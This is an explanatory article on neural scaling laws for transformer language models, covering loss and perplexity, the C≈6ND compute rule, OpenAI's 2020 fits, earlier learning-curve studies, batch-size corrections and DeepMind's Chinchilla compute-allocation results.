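# Scaling laws for transformer language models and the competition for computing power

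## Loss, parameters, data and compute: what a scaling law relates

A neural scaling law is a fitted equation that relates a neural network's performance to the resources used to train it. For language models, researchers usually measure performance by the error in predicting text, and the resources are the size of the model, the amount of text and the amount of arithmetic. The best-known fits appeared in January 2020 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, then at OpenAI. If such an equation holds beyond the training runs used to fit it, a company can estimate how well a model will predict text before paying to train it, which can make computing power seem worth stockpiling.

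### Predicting the next token

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", where the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To produce text, the program draws one word according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

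The pieces of text are tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. The tokeniser that Kaplan and colleagues used had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. After each batch, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it would give a higher probability to the tokens that came next. Predicting well takes a lot of knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "The square root of 4 is 2", where predicting the last token takes some arithmetic.

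Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token enters as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention step, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's numbers separately. Both steps consist mainly of matrix multiplications, so their arithmetic is easy to count.

The loss measures how poorly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.39, in units called nats. The loss is small when the model confidently predicts the right token (0.11 nats at a probability of 0.9) and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one (4.61 nats if the right token had a probability of 0.01). A model that gave all 50,257 tokens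 in its vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats.

The cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, is the average of these penalties over a long stretch of text, normally text that the model did not train on. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for this. The penalties use logarithms because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. A low loss therefore means that the model gives the whole passage a high probability.

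Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, as the formulas in Chang's lecture slides, *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, show. In the example above, perplexity is e^1.39 = 4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats the two measures as equivalent, and either can be computed from the other. But their percentage changes differ. When the loss falls 10%, from 3.0 to 2.7 nats, perplexity falls 26%, from 20.1 to 14.9. Pachocki also describes pretraining as training a compressor. An ideal code stores a token with probability 0.25 in two bits (−log₂ 0.25 = 2) and a more probable token in fewer, so better predictions mean smaller files.

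The loss per token depends on the tokeniser and the test text as well as on the model. Longer tokens leave more to predict at each step, so they raise the loss per token even if the model is no worse. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which outputs that score well earn a reward. (This is the Kaplan of the 2020 paper, now chief science officer at Anthropic.) Two assistants built on the same pretrained model can therefore differ a great deal in what they can do and still have the same pretraining loss.

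### Counting parameters, tokens and operations

A model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that fill its matrices. For a transformer of the standard shape, N is roughly 12 × the number of layers × the square of the width, where the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. With 48 layers and a width of 1,600, N is about 1.47 billion. Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers, out of this count because the trends were cleaner without them. Anyone comparing two fits has to check which count each uses.

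D is the number of tokens in the training text. It equals the number of tokens the model processes only if training goes through the text once. The default run in the 2020 experiments processed 131 billion tokens (250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens each) drawn from about 22 billion tokens of text, so the model went over the same text about six times. Every pass counts in full toward the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

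Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in training, usually floating-point additions and multiplications (FLOP). It can be approximated well from just the number of parameters, N, and the amount of training data, D. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the derivation in detail.

When a computer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix, it uses each entry of the matrix once, multiplying it by a number from the list and adding the product to a running total. Computing a prediction from the input therefore takes two operations per parameter for each token.

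Training also needs a backward pass, which works out from the loss how each parameter should change. At every matrix the computer calculates how the loss depends on the matrix's own entries. It must also calculate how the loss depends on the numbers that came into the matrix, because the layer before needs that result for its own adjustment. Each calculation costs as much as the forward multiplication, so the backward pass takes four operations per parameter per token. Adding the two passes gives

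C ≈ 6 × N × D.

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes a worked example from the European Commission's AI Act guidelines that agrees with the rule. The guidelines give 7.5 × 10²² FLOP for training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens, which is six times the product of those two numbers. Using a trained model requires only the forward pass, so each token then takes about 2 × N FLOP.

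The rule omits the part of attention that compares tokens with one another. This part uses no parameters, and its compute grows with the length of the text that the model handles at once. How To Scale Your Model estimates that it exceeds the rest of the compute only when that length is more than about eight times the model's width, or some 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. Mixture-of-experts models are a bigger exception. They contain many alternative feed-forward blocks and send each token through only a few, so N should be the number of parameters active for each token, which can be far below the total.

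Outsiders also can't use the rule if a company keeps N and D secret. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes both the rule and a second method that starts from the hardware. Another of the Commission's examples uses this second method to convert 370,000 hours on H100 chips into 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second.

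### Power laws and the exponent

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For loss L and compute C,

L = k × C⁻ᵅ,

where k is a constant and α, the exponent, sets how fast the loss falls. Multiplying C by ten always multiplies L by the same fraction, whatever the starting point. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log k − α × log C,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. This is why researchers draw scaling laws on log-log axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiples.

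Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05 = 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Doubling the compute cuts the loss by 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. With an exponent of 0.1, the factor would be 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, so a small error in a fitted exponent can make a long extrapolation very inaccurate.

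*The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, argues that added compute brings a very poor return. On the 2020 graph, loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a million-fold, and the axes are cropped so that the line runs from corner to corner whatever its true slope. If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. In most of computer science, a problem whose compute requirements grew that fast would be considered close to hopeless.

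The arithmetic is right, but how impressive the improvement seems depends on the unit. The same fall from 6 nats to 3 takes perplexity from about 403 to 20, which sounds much more impressive. Neither number measures the model's value to anyone, and the scaling law predicts only how much compute a lower loss requires, not whether the result justifies the expense. Forethought grants much of this. In its account, the laboratories were impressed because a large company could still afford runs thousands of times larger than any before, and the benefits might grow much faster than the loss fell.

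### The part of the loss that remains

A pure power law cannot hold forever, because it would take the loss to zero and text is not fully predictable. After "The professor said that", many continuations are reasonable, and even a perfect predictor would have to divide its probability among them. If a text reports the toss of a fair coin, no model can average less than ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats on the word that gives the result.

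Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, therefore added a constant:

L = L∞ + k × C⁻ᵅ.

They called L∞ the irreducible loss and the remaining term the reducible loss. They interpreted L∞ as an estimate of the data's entropy, or inherent unpredictability, and the reducible loss as a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. This interpretation assumes that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would model the data exactly.

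The constant turns the straight line into a curve that flattens toward L∞. The table shows this with invented numbers. Both columns of losses start at 4 nats and use an exponent of 0.05, but in the last column 1.5 of the 4 nats are irreducible.

| Compute, relative to the start | Loss with no floor | Perplexity with no floor | Loss with a floor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 54.6 | 4.00 |
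| 10 | 3.57 | 35.3 | 3.73 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 24.0 | 3.49 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 | 17.0 | 3.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 7.4 | 2.75 |

If loss falls with compute to the power 0.05 and has no floor, halving it takes about a million times the compute. If there is a floor of 1.5 nats, halving the loss from 4 nats to 2 means cutting the reducible part from 2.5 to 0.5, a factor of five, which takes 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, times the compute.

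Subtracting the floor makes the line straight again, since log(L − L∞) = log k − α × log C, but nobody knows the floor in advance. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, warns that an error in L∞ distorts the exponent. In the invented numbers, for example, someone who had only the first four rows of the last column and drew a straight line from the first to the fourth would get an exponent of 0.029 instead of 0.05. A wrong equation can still give fairly accurate forecasts over a long range, since this line would predict a loss of 2.67 at a million times the compute, against a true value of 2.75.

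For images of 8 × 8 pixels, Henighan and colleagues estimated nearly the same floor, 3.12 and 3.13 nats per token, whether they varied model size or compute. For language, they could not obtain a meaningful estimate, even with data from the largest models of the time. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted their language results without a floor. They noted that the loss must flatten before it reaches zero, but saw no sign of flattening in the range they tested.

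Further scaling can still be useful after a loss curve flattens. When Henighan and colleagues trained their image models further to classify pictures, classification kept improving with model size even where the original loss had almost stopped falling. The last small gains in prediction apparently reflected information that mattered for classification. This result may or may not carry over to text.

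Compute is also not a single ingredient, since the same C can pay for a large model and little text or for a small model and a lot. A common form of the law, which Zhao sets out, keeps the two apart:

L = L∞ + A × N⁻ᵅ + B × D⁻ᵝ.

Here A and B are constants, and N and D have separate exponents. The second term is the loss from a model too small to capture the patterns in the text, and the third is the loss from too little text to learn them from. If either term dominates, increasing the other resource does little to lower the loss. Plotting loss against compute alone therefore means assuming that N and D were chosen well at each value of C. Researchers call the split with the lowest loss for a given C compute-optimal.

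These equations summarise measurements. Zhao cautions that "law" here means a regularity across experiments with the same kind of architecture, data and tokeniser, and that a curve can change slope when a new bottleneck appears, such as a shortage of good text. Public policy nevertheless relies on these laws. Erben and colleagues cite them as a reason for using training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, but warn that the link between pretraining compute and capabilities has weakened. How far do such curves hold, and do they justify treating computing power as a strategic resource?

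## The first training experiments: OpenAI's 2020 fits and their forerunners

The most direct way to test how far such curves hold is a training sweep, a set of runs that differ only in chosen quantities such as the number of parameters or the amount of text. OpenAI's 2020 sweep made scaling laws famous, but researchers had fitted similar curves to much smaller networks since the early 1990s, partly to avoid wasting computer time on poor designs.

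### Learning curves before 2020

In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories looked for an efficient way to choose among classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. They modelled the error on new examples as a + b/lᵅ, where l is the number of training examples and a is the error that would remain with unlimited examples. They modelled the error on the training examples as a − b/lᵅ, since a network can fit a small training set more closely than a large one. The two errors therefore add up to a constant, 2a, and their difference, 2b/lᵅ, is a straight line on log-log axes. A few runs on modest amounts of data are enough to estimate a, b and α.

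Cortes and colleagues had a network for reading handwritten digits, LeNet, and a modified version that looked better after training on 12,000 digits. Training the modified version on all 60,000 would take three weeks. From three measurements, they predicted that its error would be less than half that of LeNet. They then ran the full training and got an error close to the prediction. They also warned against keeping whichever design does best on a small sample, because learning curves can cross. In their illustration, the best classifier at 10,000 examples falls behind once there are more than 15,000.

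In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu used about 50 years of GPU time to test how general such curves were. They took subsets of each training set, each about twice as large as the last, searched for the network that did best on each subset, and recorded its error on held-out examples. In translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, the error fell as a power of the number of training examples. The exponents were about 0.066 for word-level language models, 0.13 for translation and 0.3 for speech and images. At the word-level exponent, halving the loss takes about 39,000 times as much text. Theorists had mostly derived exponents of 0.5 or 1, and no existing theory explained the lower measured values.

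Changing the network's design shifted the whole curve up or down without changing its slope. Two different kinds of recurrent network, which read text one word at a time, had almost the same exponent. If this held in general, a better design would have the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed factor at every scale, and a design that did better at small scale would also do better at large scale.

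The method has a weakness, though. When the language models drifted off the line at larger data sizes, Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor tuning and searched for better settings, which usually closed much of the gap. This was sensible engineering, but it meant they were partly tuning the models to fit the line, and a real flattening of the curve would have looked much like poor tuning.

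The Baidu group fitted separate curves for data and model size. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019) combined the two in one equation. It used the sum introduced earlier (a floor, a term that shrinks with model size and a term that shrinks with data), with a correction for networks so small that they can only guess. The equation had at most six adjustable numbers, fitted to 42 to 49 combinations of model and data size for each dataset. Rosenfeld's group then fitted it only to models up to a sixteenth of full size, trained on up to an eighth of the data, and forecast the rest. The forecasts were off by 0.5% on average for a language dataset and 4.5% for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. These are good results, but they cover a small range of scales. The largest language model had only 41 million parameters,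 and the group kept every training setting constant as the models grew.

### OpenAI's sweep

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, a two-million-fold range, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. All the text came from WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three, a rough sign that somebody found the page worthwhile. Most runs used the same batch size, number of steps and schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters.

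The OpenAI team measured one law at a time. For model size, they trained models on the full dataset until the loss had nearly stopped falling. For data, they trained a single model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of the text, stopping each run when the test loss no longer improved. For compute, they took the lowest loss that any model had reached with a given number of operations, then applied a correction for batch size. They counted compute in petaflop-days (PF-days) of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each.

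| Limiting resource | Fitted law for the loss | Range of the resource | Fall in loss from doubling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | six orders of magnitude | 5.1% |
| Tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | just over two | 6.4% |
| Compute, C (in PF-days) | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | eight | 3.4% |

Each law applies only when the other resources are plentiful. The large constants are the values at which each law would predict a loss of 1 nat. They depend on the tokeniser and have no deeper meaning. The evidence is much weaker for data than for the other two, because the data range spanned only two orders of magnitude, which makes it hard to distinguish a power law from some other gentle curve. For model size, a power law clearly fitted better than a logarithm.

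Kaplan and colleagues also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and other web text. The loss on these texts was a little higher than on WebText2, but the two fell in parallel. A model's loss on the other texts depended almost entirely on how well it predicted WebText2, and hardly at all on its depth or how long it had trained. So the improvement came partly from learning patterns that were not specific to one collection of web pages.

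### One equation for size and data

To describe what happens when both the model and the text are limited, they combined two of the laws:

L = [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD.

Here αN and αD are the exponents for parameters and data, and Nc and Dc are constants like those in the table. Three principles led to this form. First, changing the tokeniser should only multiply the loss by some factor, which Nc and Dc can absorb. Second, the equation should reduce to the law for parameters alone when text is unlimited, and to the law for data alone when the model is unlimited. (When D is infinite, Dc/D vanishes and the two exponents multiply to give αN.) Third, when text is plentiful, the extra loss from having a finite amount should shrink in proportion to 1/D, because the random variation in a sample usually shrinks that way. Kaplan and colleagues considered this last principle speculative and relied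 mainly on the quality of the fit.

The fit was excellent except for the smallest dataset, of about 20 million tokens, which the model ran through in only 40 steps. The exponent for dataset size, αD, came out at 0.103 instead of 0.095. OpenAI's researchers called such differences very slight, which is true for describing the data, but they matter more for extrapolation. Halving the loss takes about 1,500 times as much text if the exponent is 0.095 and about 840 times as much if it is 0.103.

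The equation also shows when a model starts to overfit, or learn accidents of its training text that don't help with new text. The penalty depends on the ratio of N^0.74 to D, so a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text to avoid overfitting. By this rule, a model with a billion parameters needs about 23 billion tokens, which was all of WebText2. Hestness and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, with data growing faster than model size. The two groups used different networks and criteria, so both may have been right about their own experiments, but there was already no agreement on whether models or datasets should grow faster.

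### Shape and architecture

A transformer with a fixed number of parameters can be deep and narrow or shallow and wide. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and saw the loss change by only a few percent. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 reached a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. They concluded that performance depends strongly on scale and very little on shape.

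However, the exponents are so small that, under the fitted laws, lowering the loss by 3% takes almost 50% more parameters, or about 80% more compute. Shape therefore still matters to someone paying for a large training run, even though its effect on the loss is weak.

OpenAI's researchers also trained LSTMs, the leading type of recurrent network before transformers. An LSTM processes text in order and carries information forward in a running memory, whereas a transformer can directly access any earlier token in its context, which was 1,024 tokens long in these experiments. LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers of the same size but did worse on later ones, so the comparison between architectures depends on how much preceding text the model has to use.

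### Batch size and wasted compute

The compute law needed a correction because Kaplan and colleagues had used the same batch size for nearly all runs. At each step, the training algorithm uses a batch of text to estimate how to change the parameters. This estimate is mostly noise when the batch is very small. Larger batches reduce the noise, but once two different batches give nearly the same estimate, doubling the batch size doubles the computation per step for almost no gain.

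McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, had described this trade-off with a simple equation. Let S be the number of steps a run takes to reach some loss and E the number of examples it processes. Then

(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1,

where Smin is the fewest steps that could reach that loss, with enormous batches, and Emin is the fewest examples, with tiny ones. The critical batch size is Emin/Smin. A run at this batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples, which is a reasonable compromise between speed and cost.

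For transformers, Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical batch size depended on the loss and not on the size of the model:

Bcrit ≈ 2 × 10⁸ / L^4.8 tokens.

It doubles each time the loss falls by about 13%. At a loss of 4 nats it is about 270,000 tokens, and at 3 nats about 1.1 million. The standard batch of 524,288 tokens was therefore too large for the weakest models. The compute that a run would have needed with very small batches is

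Cmin = C / (1 + B/Bcrit),

or about 34% of the actual compute for reaching 4 nats and 67% for reaching 3. The correction is therefore largest where compute is smallest. It stretches the curve out to the left and makes it flatter, and the exponent drops from 0.057 to 0.050. This sounds like a minor piece of bookkeeping, but it raises the estimated cost of halving the loss from about 190,000 times the compute to about a million times.

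Zhang, Morwani and colleagues later trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of training data (*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, 2024). *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) applies their result as a power law with exponent 0.47, so that ten times as many tokens allow a batch about three times as large. In both the 2020 and 2024 accounts, model size has little direct effect. But the 2020 formula assigns the same critical batch size to two models that reach the same loss on different amounts of text, whereas the 2024 result implies a larger one for the model trained on more text.

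McCandlish and colleagues had also proposed a shortcut, estimating the critical batch size from the noise in the gradient (the computed direction of change). In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI argue that the shortcut rests on strong assumptions, and they measure the critical size directly. Kaplan and colleagues also measured it directly, so their 2020 numbers do not depend on the shortcut.

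### How to divide a compute budget

A company with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. To find the best choice, Kaplan and colleagues fitted one more equation, for a model that has plenty of text but stops after S steps:

L = (Nc/N)^0.077 + (Sc/S)^0.76,

where Sc is about 2,100 steps and S is the number of steps with very large batches. The size term, with N in it, is the loss the model would reach if training went on forever. The step term is the extra loss from stopping early.

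If the company makes the model 1% larger but uses the same amount of computation, the size term falls by 0.077%. Each step now takes 1% more computation, so the company can run 1% fewer steps, and the step term rises by 0.76%. (The batch size stays nearly the same because it depends on the loss, which hardly changes near its minimum.) The loss is lowest when these two changes cancel, which happens when the step term is 0.077/0.76, or about a tenth, of the size term. It is therefore best to stop training when the loss is still about 10% above the value it would eventually reach.

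The growth rates follow from the same equation. Since the step term is always a tenth of the size term, both are proportional to the loss. N must then grow as L^−13.0 (because 1/0.077 = 13.0) and S as L^−1.3, while the batch size grows as L^−4.8. Compute is proportional to the product of all three, so it grows as L^−19.1. Turning this around, the loss falls as C^−0.052, close to the measured exponent of 0.050, and N grows as C^(13.0/19.1), or C^0.68. The paper's own calculation gives 0.71. When Kaplan and colleagues instead read the best model size for each budget off the training runs, they got

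N ∝ C^0.73.

That leaves C^0.27 for data. With ten times the compute, a company should train a model about five times as large (10^0.73 = 5.4) on about twice as much text (10^0.27 = 1.9). Most of the extra text goes into larger batches, which more chips can process in parallel, and the number of steps grows only as C^0.03. On this account, a laboratory mainly needed more hardware to reach a lower loss, and not much more text or time.

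Large models do well under this rule because they learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss in fewer steps than small models. The last part of training, when the loss slowly approaches its limit, is also a poor use of compute. Kaplan and colleagues compared their plan with what they took to be normal practice, which was to stop training when the loss was about 2% above its limit. Their plan reached the same loss with a model 2.7 times as large, 7.7 times fewer steps and 65% less compute.

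The optimum is very flat. A model anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Choosing a slightly wrong size therefore does little harm, but the best size is hard to measure. Small errors in the loss, such as those from a learning rate that suits some runs better than others, can shift the apparent optimum a long way. If the errors change with scale, they distort the exponent.

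Extrapolated to 1,000 PF-days, the fitted formulas give a model of about 200 billion parameters trained on only about 130 billion tokens, less than one token per parameter. OpenAI released GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the same year, and Henighan and colleagues write that scaling laws were part of the motivation for it. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that many large models of this period were trained on too little text, as *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) notes.

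### Caveats and a built-in contradiction

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses in their work. They had no solid theory for any of the laws, and they wrote that without one it was hard to know when to trust the laws. They had little confidence in the formula for critical batch size far outside the range they had tested. They had not thoroughly explored very small datasets or other ways of preventing overfitting, and they might have failed to tune an important setting. They also had not tried higher learning rates for runs that stop early, which matters for the allocation rule because it depends on how well models do partway through training.

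The laws also contradict each other when extrapolated far enough. Under the allocation rule, the amount of text grows as about C^0.26, but avoiding overfitting would require it to grow as N^0.74, which is C^0.54. A company that followed the rule would therefore eventually have too little text for its models, even if it never used any text twice. With text growing this slowly, the data law predicts that the loss can fall only as C^−0.03, while the compute law predicts that it falls as C^−0.05. At some level of compute, the loss predicted by the compute law would therefore be lower than the minimum possible under the data law.

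Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the two lines cross at roughly 10⁴ PF-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, though they thought these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. At least one of the laws must fail by that point. The crossing was several orders of magnitude beyond their experiments, but 10⁴ PF-days is about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, only a third more than the 370,000-chip-hour run in the European Commission's worked example.

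They also conjectured, more boldly, that the crossing marks the point where transformers have extracted all the reliable information in text, so that 1.7 nats is a rough estimate of the entropy of language. The evidence for this is weak. Two lines with slopes of 0.03 and 0.05 are nearly parallel, so a small error in either one moves the crossing a long way. An error in one of the exponents would explain the contradiction just as well.

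### Images, video and mathematics

Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues ran similar experiments on other kinds of data. They turned pictures, video frames, pictures with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems into sequences of tokens, and trained transformers to predict the next token, as they would for text. A power law plus a constant fitted the loss well in every domain. The language row of the table uses earlier results.

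| Data | Exponent for compute | Fitted floor (nats per token) | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.048 | none found | 0.73 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 3.13 | 0.64 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.16 | 2.64 | 0.75 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 2.21 | 0.65 |
| Video | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

Language is the only row without a floor to subtract, which makes its exponent look smaller and may be why it appears to improve the slowest. The image rows are easier to compare with one another. Ten times the compute removes about 35% of the reducible loss for the smallest images and about 21% for the largest. The law takes the same form for different kinds of data, but the exponent has to be measured for each one.

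The last column surprised Henighan and colleagues the most. It shows that the best model size grew as roughly C^0.7 whatever the data. This supports putting most new compute into larger models, but less strongly than it appears to, because the new experiments shared much of their method with the old ones and could easily share a mistake. They also left out the correction for batch size, which would have required many more runs. None of the models had trained on far fewer tokens than they had parameters, although the rule eventually leads to that regime.

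The mathematics problems show that the fitted floor does not always measure how unpredictable the data is. The answer to such a problem follows from the question, so its true entropy is zero. Yet the fitted floor on the harder test problems was 0.28 nats when the group varied model size and 0.14 when they varied compute. These floors probably reflect how little the easier training problems taught the models about the harder ones, along with some error in the fit. Models of different sizes that had the same loss on the training problems also did about equally well on the harder ones, so a larger model helped only because it learned the training problems better.

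Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction between the compute and data laws for small images. Raising or lowering the exponent for the best model size by 5% moved the crossing point drastically. They suggested that large models might eventually learn everything they can from a single pass through the data. The compute curve would then bend to follow the data curve, and the best balance between model size and data might also change.

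### What a sweep can establish

A sweep is a controlled experiment. The researchers choose N and D and keep nearly everything else constant, so when the loss falls along a smooth curve, they can be confident that scale is the cause. Comparisons between different companies' products cannot give the same confidence, because the products differ in data, design and tuning all at once. The 2020 sweeps are strong evidence that, for this kind of model trained in this way, more parameters, text and compute lower the loss at a slow, steady rate across several orders of magnitude.

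The fitted numbers are less certain than the general pattern. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law research, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) point out that the choice of equation, the training setup and the fitting method can each change the resulting law. They discuss published studies that disagree on basic questions such as the best number of tokens per parameter. A good fit within the tested range does not settle such disagreements, because several equations can match the same points and then diverge outside that range.

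Learning curves do not always follow power laws. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of research on many kinds of learning algorithm, covers cases where more data does not improve performance. It also covers pairs of curves that cross, which the Bell Labs group had warned about. Experiments that use only one training recipe also cannot show how much compute a better recipe would save, or whether the saving would grow with scale.

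A sweep that measures only loss also cannot show how useful a lower loss is. Kaplan and colleagues raised this themselves. They compared the fall in loss to economic growth, which is smooth overall but doesn't reveal the technologies behind it. They thought the smooth fall in loss might likewise hide abrupt changes in what models can do.

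## The Chinchilla experiments and the dispute over how to divide compute

Two years after OpenAI's experiments, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran similar ones with larger models and recommended a different way to divide compute. Under the 2020 rule, the best model size grew with compute as C^0.73, so a company with more compute would use most of it to train a bigger model. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded from over 400 training runs that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as C^0.5.

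The largest models of the time had followed the older pattern. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and DeepMind's own Gopher (280 billion) had each trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, had trained on 270 billion, about half a token per parameter. If Hoffmann and colleagues were right, all four were far too large for the compute used to train them.

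### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best way to divide compute between model size (N) and training tokens (D).

In the first, they fixed a set of model sizes and trained each one for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak over the planned length of each run, whereas most of OpenAI's runs had shared a single schedule. They then found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. Each of these runs gave the best known choice of N and D for its level of compute. Power laws fitted to these choices had exponents of 0.50 for both parameters and tokens.

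In the second method, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. With C fixed, a larger model gets less text, so the smallest and largest models both do badly, and a graph of loss against model size is U-shaped. Hoffmann's group fitted a parabola to each curve, took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget, and fitted a power law to the nine points. The exponents were 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens. The same procedure gave a parameter exponent of 0.50 on another collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code.

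The third method fits one equation to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

This is the three-part form introduced earlier, with E for the irreducible loss. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Unlike the other two methods, this one predicts the loss for any combination of model size and amount of training text, including those nobody has trained.

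### Minimising the loss for a fixed budget

The best split follows from the equation and the rule C = 6ND. Suppose a company makes its model 1% larger and, to stay within budget, trains it on 1% less text. The size term, A/N^α, falls by α percent and the text term, B/D^β, rises by β percent. The loss is lowest when these changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives

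N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)),

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). So the exponents for allocation depend only on α and β. If the two are equal, parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute. If β is smaller, extra text reduces the loss more slowly than extra parameters do, and the company needs more of it to keep the two terms in balance. The unrounded fit, with α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, gives N growing as C^0.46 and D as C^0.54.

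By all three methods, training text should grow at least as fast as the model, but the methods give different amounts. By the first, the best amount is 8 billion tokens for a model with 400 million parameters, 205 billion tokens for 10 billion parameters, and 1.5 trillion tokens for 67 billion parameters. These ratios of 20 to 22 tokens per parameter are the source of the well-known rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

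If D = 20N, then C = 120N², so N is the square root of C/120. Ten times the compute is therefore enough to train a model about three times as large (√10 ≈ 3.2) on about three times as much text. Under the 2020 rule, the model would be five times as large, with only twice the text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of Gopher's size would be the best use of compute only with 17 times Gopher's compute and 5.9 trillion tokens. Under the new rule, laboratories would still need computing power, but they would also need far more text than anyone was using.

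*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still gives the rule as about 20 tokens per parameter, but stresses that this ratio is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Companies often train smaller models on many more tokens per parameter because smaller models cost less to run.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

To test the result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla on roughly Gopher's budget, which they put at 5.76 × 10²³ operations. They estimated the best size for this budget at 40 to 70 billion parameters and chose the top of the range, partly for efficiency. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times as much text. The published equation gives these losses:

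| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Text term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Gopher's size term is already tiny, so more parameters would hardly have lowered its loss. Most of its avoidable loss comes from too little training text. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises the loss by 0.03 nats, while its extra training text lowers it by 0.09.

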